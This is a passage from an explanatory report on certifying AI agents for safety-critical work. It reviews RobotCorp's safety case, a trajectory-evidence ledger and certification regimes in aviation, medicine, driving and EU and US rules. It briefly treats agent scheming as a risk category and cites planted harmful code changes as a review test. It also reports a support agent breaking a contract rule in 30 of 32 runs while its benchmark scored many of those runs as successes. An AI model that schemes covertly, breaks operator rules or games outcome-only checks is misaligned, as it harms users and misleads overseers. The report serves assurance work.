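*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a much longer case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. Its limit is also 1 in 10,000, but this is the probability of any unacceptable harm over three months, not the failure rate per request. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products the agent helped write.

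The case divides this limit among the possible causes of harm. Harm involving human malice gets 1 in 20,000. Honest mistakes by the agent and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal of its own, get 1 in 40,000 each. The shares add up to the limit, so the division is valid as long as every possible harm belongs to one of these causes.

Scheming could do harm through the product code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The limit claimed for the product code alone, 1 in 40,000, uses up the case's whole allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for direct actions. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet set the two allocations or justified the figure. A gap like this is easy to miss in a long document, but a certifier can find it with simple arithmetic.

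Most of the evidence in the code review branch is labelled "to be gathered". The branch is still useful because it specifies what someone would have to measure, including the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks catch. It also requires reviewers to assess each change before they see the agent's explanation of it. The exercise changed RobotCorp's decision to one about whether to pay for more safety work, because the company had no basis yet for deploying the agent.

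The hospital could divide its limit the same way, reserving half for forged requests. It would then have to show that ordinary requests fail at most once in 20,000, which takes 59,914 clean runs with a perfect grader. It couldn't test forged requests the same way, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers.

RobotCorp's case also borrowed an argument from Google DeepMind that the model lacks the ability to scheme. The evidence for this argument proved weak on review, and Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the argument from later versions. They note that companies building on frontier models would benefit from ready-made safety cases for those models, but developers don't currently provide them. The hospital would also lack a ready-made safety case, so it would have to rely on testing the whole agent.

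They worry more that a case can look coherent even though nobody understands it, particularly if an AI system wrote it. They propose that whoever makes the decision should be able to explain the case, reason from it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests of these abilities but haven't tried them on anyone. At the hospital, a certifier could ask the person signing what would happen to the claim if twice as many requests came from patients on many medicines.

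### Keeping different kinds of evidence apart

The eight kinds of evidence in the file can't simply be added up, because they support claims of different strengths. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that gives each requirement a separate entry and distinguishes three strengths of claim. An exact claim holds on every run under stated assumptions. A risk bound limits a probability, at a stated confidence, for a stated mix of tasks. A suite result shows only that the agent broke no rule on a particular set of tests. In the hospital's file, F is meant to be exact, C is a risk bound, and the agreement on 50 records is a suite result.

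Huang tried the ledger on 456 published runs of a telecom support agent on a version of τ-bench. The benchmark's grader failed 231 of them. Checking them against 19 substantive rules raised the number of runs with a suspected problem to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. The other 49 are not certified as good, because each method checks only for its own kind of failure.

One rule prohibited the agent from restoring a phone line if records showed that its contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome. A gate that blocks the command would have stopped all 30 violations. It would guarantee compliance with the rule, but only for the system with the gate, and nobody has tested how the agent behaves after a refusal.

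Another rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent never broke it. Yet in one run the agent checked twice, told the customer that plenty of data was left, and then sold a $2 top-up. Similarly, an agent could follow a rule to open the allergy list and still ignore the allergies on it.

The ledger also shows why a good result on outcomes can't stand in for compliance with rules:

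> probability of breaking a rule ≤ probability of a failure the grader flags + probability of a broken rule the grader passes

More test runs can lower the first term without giving any information about the second. In Huang's evaluation, the agent never broke a rule about making one tool call at a time in 456 runs, but those runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Huang therefore counts tasks rather than runs, which gives a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the violation rate. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.66%.

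### What certifiers ask for today

None of the regimes described here already has a procedure for certifying an agent to a limit like the hospital's, and they differ in how much they rely on measured performance.

| Regime | Measured failure rate | Sound process |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation rules for machine learning | Measured model performance, but no general failure rate for learned software | Yes, mainly this |
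| US medical device rules | Usually measured performance, with targets that depend on the device | Yes |
| UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles | The developer chooses the measures and limits | Yes, organized as a safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy must be declared, with no general minimum | Yes |
| US guidance on AI evaluation | Advice on measurement, no required rate | Advice only |
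| AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents | Results of adversarial tests, not a failure rate in ordinary use | Yes |

### Aviation

Regulators approve conventional aviation software largely because engineers can show which requirement each part of the code fulfills, a property called traceability. Trained machine learning models lack this traceability because developers can't link a requirement to particular weights.

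The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its notice of proposed amendment 2025-07. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and a later extension will cover generative AI. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. Most of the requirements concern process, but in its earlier *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the agency also asks applicants for measurable bounds on how well a model generalizes to new data.

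The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and addresses learned AI first. The same distinction separates offline refinement from online adaptation. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so an applicant can't show compliance with it.

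Both agencies are involved with ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing. The draft in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) was titled "Process Standard", which is a fair description of the approach. Their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE planned a separate report on the gaps for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027. None of these documents gives a language-model agent a route to approval for safety-critical work in an aircraft.

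### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products as medical devices. A developer usually has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or, for a new type, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The FDA expects sound development and quality control as well as measured performance.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI the agency allowed to work without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 participants, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases, against a target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval went down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't show that the true rate was above the target. Missing about one case in eight may be acceptable for a screening test that reaches people who would otherwise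 go unexamined. The same error rate would be unacceptable for prescriptions, so a single threshold for medical AI makes little sense.

The first question about a renewal agent would be whether it is a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians, but only if those clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that issues renewals by itself would probably not qualify.

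The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device that will change. Under its 2024 guidance on AI software, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The hospital's extra questions about bleeding would suit such a plan, with the 1,796 clean runs as the pass mark. "Switch to the provider's newest model" would probably be too vague, because nobody can describe in advance what that model will do differently.

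### Driving

UL 4600 requires developers of driverless vehicles to write a safety case, have it independently assessed and keep it up to date. It prescribes topics the case must address, but does not require a particular design, number of test miles or maximum crash rate. Developers choose safety performance indicators and monitor them, so a real-world result can show that part of the safety case was wrong.

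The trucking company Aurora published a safety case framework in 2021. Aurora supports the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads by arguing that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. It completed its safety case before it began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. The public framework shows the structure of the argument, but an outsider can't check the conclusion without the supporting evidence.

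Developers of self-driving cars have good reason not to rely on test miles alone. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

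Ten years later, the distance no longer looks impossible, mainly because companies collect most of their miles in service. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have averaged about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a count of deaths still shows little. Crashes with serious injuries are more frequent and therefore more informative. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million of those miles, Waymo's researchers found about 85% fewer such crashes than a human benchmark. That result depends on how well the benchmark matches the cars' routes, and Waymo couldn't have produced it before release.

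Counting deaths also requires defining failure. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. That death counts if the claim covers every crash involving a Waymo, but may not if it covers only crashes the Waymo helped cause.

### The EU's accuracy rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs. Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a confidence bound, so a provider could declare 95% accuracy on a test that includes few of the dangerous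 cases.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The amendment changed the schedule for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

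Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its standards. Providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The standards will therefore largely determine whether "appropriate" means a measured limit or a documented procedure.

### US guidance on evaluating agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a program for agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry standards, open protocols, and agent security and identity. This work helps control what an agent can access, but it doesn't measure how often the agent gives the wrong medicine.

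NIST's evaluation guidance is closer to the hospital's problem. The agency's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers agents as well as models, but NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Princeton researchers commenting on the draft urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone isn't enough. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, leaves agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise additional problems. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to the work of Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

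NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, offers a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. A custom assessment suits a hospital better than a general benchmark, although the hospital still has to choose its own limit. NIST also runs voluntary tests on data the developers haven't seen, which could give a certifier an independent version of the sealed test. However, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results because there are few tasks so far.

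Some of the newest government guidance covers dangers other than poor reliability. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, but following the advice to retain evidence and prepare a shutdown would improve the hospital's file too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published for comment in November, covers uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users.

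### Private certificates

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, safety and reliability. The vendor pays for certification. The auditor Schellman describes a process in which AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and finally an independent auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another auditor, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs.

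Fieldguide (2026), a company that makes AI agents for auditors, announced that its certification involved thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. But 3,000 scenarios without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and only for attacks like those tested. They would not measure the failure rate for ordinary renewals. Fini, a vendor of customer service agents, writes that AIUC-1 produces pass rates for individual controls and no overall score. Separate pass rates are better than a misleading average, but a buyer needs to see them.

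In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises three concerns about who controls AIUC-1 certification. The vendor decides which agent the certificate covers and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

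AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. If a policy excluded patient injuries, the insurer would have little financial reason to look for tenfold overdoses. The hospital can treat the certificate as evidence about security controls if it uses the same agent version and tools that were certified.

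### Failure rates or process evidence

Some experts want a certificate to state a tested failure rate, while others think that for AI agents the certifier has to rely mostly on how developers built and controlled the system. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical work needs. They also cite a safety benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%.

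Nobody can list every failure in advance, but random sampling can find failures without a list, as long as they are common enough to appear in a sample the budget allows, the graders can recognize them, and future requests resemble the sample. These conditions are much easier to meet for a renewal agent than for a general assistant.

Aviation is the best argument for process evidence. Regulators have relied on it for flight software for decades, and airliners have become extremely safe. But regulators have also had decades of service records to learn from, and certified flight software changes slowly. Agents have no comparable record, and a provider may replace the model within months. Good process also includes monitoring after release, and Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) report that best practices and validated methods for this are still at an early stage.

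The main weakness of process evidence is that nobody knows what failure rate a given process produces. Two vendors could follow the same procedures and hold the same certificate, while one vendor's agent makes a hundred times as many harmful errors as the other's. Testing can at least show that a numerical claim is false, but such a claim can also give false comfort, as RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 40,000 would if someone quoted it without mentioning that the evidence was still missing.

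The sensible choice of evidence depends on how much testing each limit would require. The hospital can test its limit of 1 in 10,000 with about a month's worth of requests, so a certifier has little reason to accept process evidence alone for that claim. Testing a limit of 1 in a million for tenfold overdoses would take about 3 million runs without a failure, or eight years of requests. Removing the dose field from the agent's tool gives better protection with far less effort. For forged requests, the certifier has to rely on access controls, testers' attempts to break them, and judgment about who might attack.
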